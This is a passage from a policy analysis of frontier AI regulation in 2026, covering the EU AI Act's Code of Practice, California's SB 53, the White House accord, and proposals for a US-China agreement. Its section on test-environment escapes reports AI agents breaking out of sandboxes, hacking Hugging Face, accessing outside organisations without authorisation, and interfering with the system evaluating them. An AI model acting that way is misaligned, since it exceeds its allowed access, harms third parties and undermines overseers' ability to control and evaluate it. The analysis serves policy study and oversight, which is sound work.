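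Providers must explain how their tiers show that the risk is acceptable, and apply the tiers with a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that miss some of a model's capabilities, later improvements to the model, and users getting round the safeguards. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size. Providers must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but they can give the estimate as a verbal rating such as "moderate" or "critical".

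If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, or expects that it soon will be, it may not go ahead until it has fixed the problem. Depending on the case, it must hold the model back, restrict access, or withdraw a model already on sale, then add safeguards and assess the risk again. In Seoul, companies made a similar promise to stop, which several developers have since weakened in their own frameworks.

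CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose the level of risk they deem acceptable. It sees the main protection in the requirement to set criteria in advance, which stops a company from adjusting its tolerance when a release is at stake. But providers may update their frameworks at any time, as long as the new version is at least state-of-the-art and comes with a log of what changed and why. The Code sets no waiting period between an update and a release, and the AI Office has to receive the new version within five business days. The protection therefore depends on whether the Office objects when a provider changes a risk tier.

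### From cyber offence to a release decision

Cyber offence shows how the work divides in practice.

| Step | What the Code fixes | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems | Nothing |
| Scenarios | Each risk needs some | How many and how detailed |
| Testing | State-of-the-art methods, including open-ended tests | The tasks, the number of attempts and the computing budget |
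| Tier | Measurable, based on ability, with one tier still unreached | The level |
| Safety margin | It must cover weak tests, later improvements and failing safeguards | The size |
| Release | No release while the risk is unacceptable | Whether the risk is acceptable |

Suppose a provider uses the simulated attack on a corporate network that Anterola and colleagues proposed as a lowest threshold. The provider's tier begins when a model completes all 32 steps of the attack in at least half of its attempts, using a fixed amount of computing. To leave a margin, the provider treats the tier as reached at 40%.

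The model succeeds in two attempts out of ten. This is below the line, but with so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. A provider that took the safety margin seriously would either treat the tier as reached or test further. If the model then succeeded in 10 attempts out of 50, the upper end of the interval would fall to about 34%, and the provider could release it without the extra safeguards. If it succeeded in 30 out of 50, the safeguards for that tier would apply. These might include blocking requests for help with attacks and limiting the strongest version to customers the provider has vetted. The provider would then reassess the risk and could release the model if it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

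A second provider might set its first tier at breaking into well-defended systems, which is much harder. With the same model and the same 30 successes, it would conclude that the model had not reached the tier and release it with no added protection. This tier also meets the Code's three conditions, because it is measurable, is based on ability, and is above the model's present level. To object, the AI Office would have to argue that the tier was not "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk.

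This is the same disagreement as the one between developers A and B in the earlier example, but now a regulator is involved. The Code gives the regulator a way to narrow it. When providers compile and model their risks, they must take into account relevant information that the AI Office sends them or publishes. The Office could therefore circulate a common estimate of how many criminal groups might attempt such attacks, or of how much damage a successful attack would do, without revising the Code. Providers would have to consider the estimate but would not have to adopt it.

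The templates in use show how much the Code leaves to companies. METR's (2025) sample framework, based mainly on the Safety and Security chapter, combines example language with placeholders for the company to fill.

### What the AI Office receives and what it can reject

Signatories give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework. For each new model, they must also send it a report that justifies the decision to go ahead and lists the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report compares the risk with and without safeguards and includes test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Signatories attach any reports by outside evaluators. For their most capable models, they send an updated report at least every six months if anything relevant has changed.

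The Office does not approve any of this before release, whereas a British nuclear operator cannot approve its own safety case. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, but a provider acting in good faith may send a shorter interim version and deliver the rest within 15 business days. The public sees less than the Office does, since providers publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

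Serious incidents have separate reporting deadlines, counted from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The power to reject a provider's reasoning comes from the Act. Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order a provider to correct its conduct or reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or make the provider withdraw it. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500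 million, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights and source code and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. When it appoints outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, which addresses the worry that evaluators depend on the companies they judge.

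In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens a case if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage. These measures can include a ban on putting the model on the market. Ordinarily, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for an answer. The EU therefore has a power close to the one the US Commerce Department used against Anthropic's Fable 5, but the EU's is tied to duties published in advance.

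The Office may not have enough staff to use these powers fully. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Code's chairs had asked for 100 in the safety unit alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, but most of them have other jobs, in universities or elsewhere. Challenging a provider's tiers requires people who can build an alternative risk model, and the Commission will have to compete with providers to hire them.

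### The agents that left their test environments

The Commission's first hard case concerns loss of control. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

By early September the Commission had begun to use its new powers, sending some developers of the most advanced models requests for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the developers, and that Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said it had left out some it was already in close contact with.

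OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss-of-control incidents.

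Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January, and that it also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

#### Whether research is exempt

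Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. Their argument from the wording is strong, because both incidents happened during tests and Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company puts it on the market.

Under the same paragraph, the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into real companies is acting in the real world, but neither developer meant it to. Elsewhere the Act describes real-world testing as following a written plan that sets out its aims, place and duration, so the phrase does not clearly cover an accidental escape.

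The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. If the exemption removed everything that happens before release, the word "development" would cover much less. A defender of the exemption could answer that the duty begins when a model goes on sale and covers only development after that. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The complaint would then concern how the companies assessed and managed the danger.

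A separate exemption covers models developed solely for scientific research. It looks less useful to commercial developers, because they do research on models in order to sell them or their successors. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a Code under which they assess risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. Signing it makes it harder for them to call such assessment unreasonable, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the scope of the law.

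The outcome matters well beyond these two companies. An agent could escape during internal testing, before the model has any customers. If the exemption covers that testing, a provider's tiers for loss of control have legal force only once the model is on sale, and a developer could run its most dangerous experiments under nothing stricter than its own voluntary policy.

### California's law

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first American legislation on frontier AI safety and a milder successor to a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 does not include the vetoed bill's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

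California's law defines the harm more exactly than the EU texts do. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

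The legislature narrowed the definition before passing the bill. A California State Assembly analysis lists exemptions for information publicly available in much the same form, for losses in share value, and for lawful activity by the federal government. The law therefore doesn't cover the Pentagon's lawful use of a model, just as the EU's law doesn't cover military use.

The figures describe how bad an event must be, but a risk threshold also needs a probability, which "foreseeable and material" does not supply. If one developer accepts a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing such an event and another accepts only 1 in a million, both could write those limits into their frameworks, follow them and comply with the law. Ten developers like the first would cause an average of one catastrophe a century, compared with one every 100,000 years for ten like the second.

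#### Publish it, then follow it

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties for developers. Large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework and send California's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. The law counts a model as frontier if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure.

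A framework must explain how the company defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects model weights from theft. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft found that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for such plans, and the final law kept that approach. The company must also follow its framework, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

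These rules forbid a company from ignoring its published thresholds but let it replace them. SB 53 was in force in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to remove the commitment to hold back dangerous models, but the law gave California no power to object. Anthropic also publishes a separate framework for complying with SB 53, so it can change its voluntary policy without changing the document it is legally bound to follow.

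The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. For a company with billions in revenue, that is small compared with the cost of delaying a release, although a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might hurt more. California also has nothing like the Commission's right to inspect a model. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does protect whistleblowers, which makes tips more likely.

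California's text is clearer than the EU's on internal use, though. Developers must assess catastrophic risk from models that they use only inside the company, so the duty doesn't depend on whether a model is on the market. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, they must also send summaries of these assessments to the state. California's rules on incident reporting are weaker. The final amendments limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A developer may therefore have no duty to report an agent that escapes a test and breaks into another company without hurting anyone, unless the agent deceived the developer in a way that revealed a higher catastrophic risk. The EU's Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious breach of that kind.

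*California SB 53* (2025) leaves open how safe is safe enough. In its findings, the California Legislature gives transparency as the aim and accepts that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks that need further legislation.

#### Other states and the federal government

New York has taken a similar approach. When its RAISE Act and California's SB 53 were still bills, MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that each applied only to large developers of frontier models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

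The federal government is the main threat to such laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft federal legislation that would override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override one or a court could strike it down. Supporters of SB 53 disagree about what should replace it. A federal version would cover the whole country, but critics such as Americans for Responsible Innovation fear that copying California's text would lock in a weak standard instead of a stronger one. If Congress overrode the state laws and put nothing in their place, American developers would again be free to ignore their own frameworks in the United States.

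### What the laws add, and where national borders limit them

The EU's main addition to the Seoul promises is a regulator that can check a company's reasoning. Providers must submit their tiers and tests to the AI Office, which can obtain the model and run its own tests. The Act also stops providers from quietly leaving out cyberattacks or loss of control. The AI Office has not yet shown that it will reject a tier as too loose, and until it does, providers have little reason to set stricter tiers than their rivals.

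California's addition is narrower but easier to enforce, because a court can decide whether a company followed its own published text without first deciding what level of risk is reasonable. The drawback is that a company can make compliance easy by promising little, a weakness shared by the London participants' proposal to check companies against their own frameworks. A developer subject to both laws faces pressure from each, since Californians can read its framework in full and the Commission can examine the evidence behind it. But the documents it prepares under the two laws may differ, and no authority has the job of comparing them.

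Both laws reach foreign companies to some extent. The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. But the strongest order the Commission can give is to keep a model out of that market. A developer could obey and keep selling the model in the United States or Asia, and a pathogen made with its help could still reach Europe. A developer that never sells in the EU has no obligations to the Commission.

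One clause of the Code shows how much a regional law depends on developers elsewhere. Signatories must protect their models from theft, except for any model less capable than one that people can already download. The exemption is reasonable because thieves would gain little from stealing such a model. But when a developer anywhere in the world publishes the weights of a stronger model, signatories no longer have to secure weaker ones, and the EU cannot stop the publication if the developer is beyond its reach.

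Neither law limits the combined risk from all developers. A common limit on uplift would, but the EU could impose one only on models sold in Europe. Developers could also object, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy, that a careful company just falls behind its competitors.

The texts leave room for an international floor. Under the Code, providers must consider relevant information from the international network of AI safety institutes once the AI Office endorses it, and may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same matters. In California, developers must explain in their frameworks how they approach the use of national and international standards. If governments agreed on a common threshold, European regulators could bring it to every provider's attention at once, and Californian developers would have to address it publicly. Neither text would require a company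 to adopt it.

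## The White House accord and proposals for an agreement with China

The European Union can keep a model out of its market but cannot control what developers do elsewhere. The US and Chinese governments have direct authority over most frontier developers. In September 2026 President Trump settled on a voluntary accord with six American companies. Some company leaders and outside experts want to go further, through federal legislation or an agreement with China.

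### What the companies promised

Trump signed the accord on 29 September with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but its other title, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is more informative. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

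Each company agreed to set up four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
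2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies will also meet regularly to update their standards as models improve. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law.

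The accord requires each company to have an outside evaluator, which is more than the companies promised in Seoul. All of them except Nvidia were among the original signatories there, and they agreed only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models.

The evaluator, however, assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. Suppose a company builds a filter that blocks step-by-step instructions for growing a pathogen but allows help with troubleshooting a failed experiment. If the filter does that, the company passes, even if troubleshooting is the help a novice needs most. Developers A and B in the earlier example, whose limits on uplift differed by a factor of ten, could both pass.

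### Whether the accord forbids anything

The clause on hacking is the closest the accord comes to forbidding an outcome. It followed several incidents. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The clause is incomplete as a red line because it covers only *unintended* access. A model that breaks into a network on the orders of its developer or a government customer would not violate it. Whose intentions count when a criminal customer gives the order is also unclear. A ban on entering any system without its owner's permission would be stricter and easier to test, but it would need exceptions for police and intelligence agencies, which may be one reason to avoid it.

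For biological and chemical threats, the companies promised only to monitor their models. The accord sets no level of ability at which they must add safeguards and no point at which they must stop, and it does not mention self-replication. On paper, it is much weaker than the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot bring under its own threshold. The accord doesn't cancel that promise, but the federal government did not take the chance to restate it.

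The US government may have more specific, unpublished criteria. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). There are good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a published test for weapons knowledge could help people trying to build weapons, and developers could train models to pass it. But other countries cannot adopt a threshold they have not seen, and researchers cannot check whether it is strict enough.

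### Praise and criticism

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions of frontier AI governance unanswered. Trump made a version of the usual case for self-regulation when he told reporters that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start".

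The lack of an alternative also counts in the accord's favour. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a stopgap while Congress is at an impasse and Trump opposes federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made a House task force's earlier proposals obsolete. A requirement to hire an outside evaluator is better than no federal rules.

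Critics compare the accord with regulation. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described the commitments as voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #83*). The same issue covered Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

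The accord sets no penalty for companies that breach it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who use models for harm. That would not deal with a company that neglects its audits. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers and so might have a case against one that falsely advertised its compliance.

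Internal controls also fail when managers overrule the people who run them. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security months before the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. The second and fourth layers address this problem by giving the internal team authority and its own line to the board. Whether they would have helped depends on how willing the board was to delay a product, which the accord cannot control.

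Existing law puts some of the missing pressure on developers. Lawyers have filed a class action against OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach, arguing that the company is responsible even though its agents acted autonomously. If they win, developers will have a financial reason to prevent such breaches whatever the accord requires. But courts award damages only after the harm, so liability is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible.

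In December the White House's AI task force told the companies to have internal safety teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. It is unknown what will happen to a company that misses these deadlines, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Journalists can still check part of the accord by asking in January whether each company has an evaluator and who it is. They will find it harder to learn what the evaluator found, because under the accord its reports go to the company's own board.

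In the same week, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. They include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keeping humans in control. It is unclear whether the principles are binding. They come closer than the White House accord to naming an outcome to avoid, which is loss of human control, but they are even less specific about how to avoid it.

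### Amodei's plan for a slower frontier

Three weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive had asked for something more demanding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up, though he expected progress to still seem fast. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents exceeded their task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

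Amodei proposed action inside frontier companies, among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China. These levels depend on one another because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and a country whose companies all slow down may lose ground to another country. In February, Anthropic had used the point about companies to explain why it dropped its promise to pause. In September, Amodei instead concluded from it that others should be made to slow down as well.

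His second essay, published on 30 November, turned to legislation. The headings in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, list five principles:

1. Developers must assess risks.
2. Developers must submit to testing and auditing.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human involvement.
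5. Developers pace the frontier.

The first two resemble the duties in the EU's Code of Practice and the White House accord, but would have the force of law. Embedded evaluators would go further than either, because they could see how a company develops a model as well as the tests it chooses to share. This could have mattered in February, when Anthropic alone judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automated research.

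The speed limit is the closest of the five to a floor set by the state. It would forbid a process instead of an ability, and enforcing it would require a precise definition of that process. Anthropic's own attempts to define a threshold for this risk are discouraging, since it has repeatedly rewritten it. A regulator would need a measure that doesn't depend on how a company interprets its own research trends.

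Anthropic adopted some restrictions on itself, including a delay to its next training run and a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

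#### How long a slowdown would have to last

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about the third level. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. American companies would use up their lead over China well before they finished the work, so an agreement with China is probably necessary.

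Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

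Whether Amodei's domestic plan is enough depends on how long the safety work will take and how long the American lead will last. A domestic speed limit could suffice if the work takes six months and the lead is a year, but it would only delay the problem if the work takes five years. Neither man can measure how long the work will take, and a cautious government would plan for the longer period.

#### The charge of regulatory capture

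OpenAI also published its ideas on regulation around this time. Bill Gates followed with an open letter asking Congress to act immediately and to create a standalone AI regulator. New debates are likely in the next Congress, which Democrats will lead.

Opponents suspect that companies ask for rules that suit them, a problem economists call regulatory capture. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts this accusation.

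The charge needs a separate answer for each proposal. Auditing and embedded evaluators cost a small developer about as much as a large one, so a rule that covered everybody would favour Anthropic and OpenAI. Lawmakers can address this by exempting small companies, as California does from its heaviest duties. A speed limit is harder to judge. It would hold back the leading company most, which counts against the charge, but it might also protect that company's lead by preventing others from overtaking it quickly.

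In a hybrid design, regulatory capture is most likely when a prohibition is translated into a threshold. A legislature doesn't need any company's advice to forbid AI assistance in a biological attack, but it will need technical help to decide what level of ability is too dangerous. If that help comes mainly from developers, they could obtain a legal threshold that their own models already comply with.

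### Wagman's proposal for agreeing only on catastrophe

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, starts from Amodei's third level, which she considers by far the hardest. She argues that the two governments are unlikely to agree soon on privacy, censorship, military use or the values that AI should serve, and don't need to. Neither benefits from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, speed up the development of their successors, evade oversight or enable catastrophic biological or cyber harm, so she argues that international coordination should begin with those dangers.

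She also argues that a rule that takes effect only once a model can replicate by itself would come too late, so the governments should agree in advance on warning signs. If those signs show that developers are approaching a dangerous capability faster than safeguards can keep up, they would slow or pause specified steps in development before anyone reaches it. She thinks this is more realistic than negotiating a permanent global speed limit.

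Wagman's plan would move the translation step from companies to the two governments. This would prevent the disagreement between developers A and B but leave a difficult technical judgement to rival governments.

Her examples of warning signs also differ greatly in how easily a foreign government could observe them.

| Warning sign | What a rival state could see |
|---|---|
| AI systems carry out a rapidly growing share of AI research | Very little, because the evidence is in companies' internal records |
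| Models make more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations | Very little without access to the tests |
| Models move sharply towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities | Something after release, by testing the models, but little before |
| Companies use unusually large amounts of computing power | Some of it, from chip purchases, construction and electricity use |
| Development practices reduce what people can see of increasingly autonomous systems | Very little without knowing how the developer trains and runs them |

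Computing power is the easiest sign to monitor from outside, but experts at the London session doubted that it reliably indicates danger. Embedded evaluators could observe the other signs, but Wagman points out that they solve the problem within a laboratory, not between strategic rivals. The United States would have little reason to believe a report from evaluators China had chosen, and vice versa.

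#### Why trust might not be necessary

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that keeping the agreement is the sensible choice. A simple calculation with invented values shows what this requires.

Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 3 and an open race at 1. If one secretly races while the other holds back, it gets 5. If the other side notices, it starts racing too, and both end up with 1. With a 50% chance of detection, cheating is worth 3 on average, the same as restraint. Above 50%, a government does better by keeping the agreement, even if it distrusts its rival completely. Sanctions that cost a detected cheater a further 4 would lower the chance of detection needed to deter cheating to 25%.

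| Value of racing undetected | Chance of detection needed without sanctions | Chance needed with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 75% | 50% |

The second row describes a government that expects a decisive advantage from winning. Beliefs about the danger matter as much. If a government thought catastrophe unlikely and valued mutual restraint at only 2, it would need a 75% chance of detection in the first case without sanctions. The less convinced either side is of the danger, the better the monitoring has to be, which is why Wagman's narrow focus on catastrophe is important to her argument.

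The calculation makes the optimistic assumption that the honest side can catch up once it discovers the cheating. If it discovered the cheating only after a year of secret progress, it might end up far worse off than in an open race, and fear of that outcome could keep it from signing. An agreement would therefore need monitoring that is quick as well as reliable. It would also have to cover military programmes, which company frameworks don't cover, because each government could otherwise move the forbidden work there.

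Wagman's confidence that rivals can cooperate without trust comes partly from her work against money laundering. She led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards in the field. The United States and China both belong to the task force. Countries assess one another's controls, and the task force publishes lists of those that fall short, which makes banks elsewhere more cautious about dealing with them. Israel was on such a list from 2000 to 2002 and passed a law against money laundering in that period.

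The precedent is more encouraging for smaller countries than for the United States and China. The task force has never listed either country, and a listing would probably do little to them. Money laundering also leaves records at banks in several countries, so one government can often check what another reports, but unreleased AI models leave few traces outside the company that trained them.

### The scientists' list from Beijing

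Chinese and Western scientists had already agreed on what to forbid. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed the consensus statement on red lines mentioned earlier. Its five prohibitions overlap heavily with Wagman's list and very little with the White House accord.

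| Subject | Beijing scientists, 2024 | Wagman, 2026 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying and self-improvement | None without explicit human approval and assistance | A shared catastrophe to prevent | Not named |
| Control | No system may unduly increase its own power and influence | Evasion of oversight is a shared catastrophe | Companies monitor whether models behave as intended |
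| Deception | No system may consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other red lines | Manipulated evaluations are a warning sign | Not named |
| Weapons | No system may substantially increase the ability to design weapons of mass destruction or break the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Catastrophic biological harm | Companies monitor biological and chemical threats |
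| Cyberattacks | No system may autonomously carry out attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Catastrophic cyber harm | No hacking in "unintended ways" |

The scientists also proposed a way to enforce the list. Governments would register models and training runs above certain levels of computation or capability. Developers would have to demonstrate convincingly, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross a red line. States would set the prohibitions, and companies would bear the burden of proof, much as nuclear operators do in Britain.

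Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" still need translating into thresholds. The ban on self-improvement has also become harder to accept since 2024, because the scientists' red line covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, and companies now routinely use their models to help build the next ones. How much human involvement amounts to "assistance" was a fairly abstract question at the time, but the answer could now decide whether most frontier developers are already in breach.

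The signatories did not speak for their governments, so the statement is better evidence of experts' views than of states' views. It does suggest that choosing the subjects would not be the main obstacle to an agreement. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework that is also close to Wagman's approach, with "red lines" for intolerable levels of risk and "yellow lines" that give early warning. Some Chinese institutions therefore already work with the kind of warning signs she wants the governments to share.

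### What the two governments have accepted

The most specific limit on AI that American and Chinese leaders have endorsed together dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a true red line, since no safeguard would make it acceptable for AI to control that decision. The promise was easy to make because neither government wanted to hand over the decision, and it does not limit what companies may build.

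In 2026 the United States and China reached their narrow deal on AI incidents, and the Trump administration rejected global governance of AI at the UN General Assembly and Security Council. China publicly supports global governance. In July 2025 it became the first major power to formally propose an international AI institution, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. The proposed world AI cooperation organisation could be based in Shanghai.

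A country can support an international institution without accepting limits on its own developers. An organisation devoted mainly to sharing technology and training would help many of the countries that came to the UN's Geneva meeting, and it would extend China's influence without restraining any Chinese developer. The United States could oppose a universal body and still sign a bilateral deal, which would suit an administration that dislikes the UN process. The incident deal fits that pattern. Public positions on global governance are therefore a poor guide to whether a narrow agreement on catastrophic risks is possible.

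### Legal forms for an agreement

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, published in Just Security the day after Wagman's Fortune article, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that company leaders' warnings require urgent international legal work. Governments could choose among several legal forms, which differ in speed and force.

A treaty would be the strongest form of agreement, but in the United States it needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The president can conclude an executive agreement without the Senate, although a later president may find it easier to abandon than a treaty. A joint political statement, like the one on nuclear weapons, is the quickest option but is not legally binding.

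For an American developer, the form of an agreement matters less than the government's domestic powers to enforce it. A promise to Beijing doesn't by itself authorise the president to halt a company's training run, and Congress has passed no law that does. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June relied on export controls, which are better suited to deciding who may receive a model than whether a company may develop one. A federal law like the one Amodei proposes could fill this gap, which is one way his second level supports the third.

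Lawyers could also build on existing obligations. The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which requires each member to prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory, and some participants in the London session wanted courts to apply the weapons conventions to AI. The UN General Assembly can also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, and no great power can veto the request. In 2025 the court advised that states have a duty to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and it could conceivably give a similar opinion on AI. Such opinions do not bind states, though, and judges would be unlikely to specify how much laboratory help a model may give.

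### Whether agreement would come in time

Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions with Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Events in 2026 only partly support the comparison. The White House accord came about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is quick for any government, but this was partly because it contained little that the companies might have refused.

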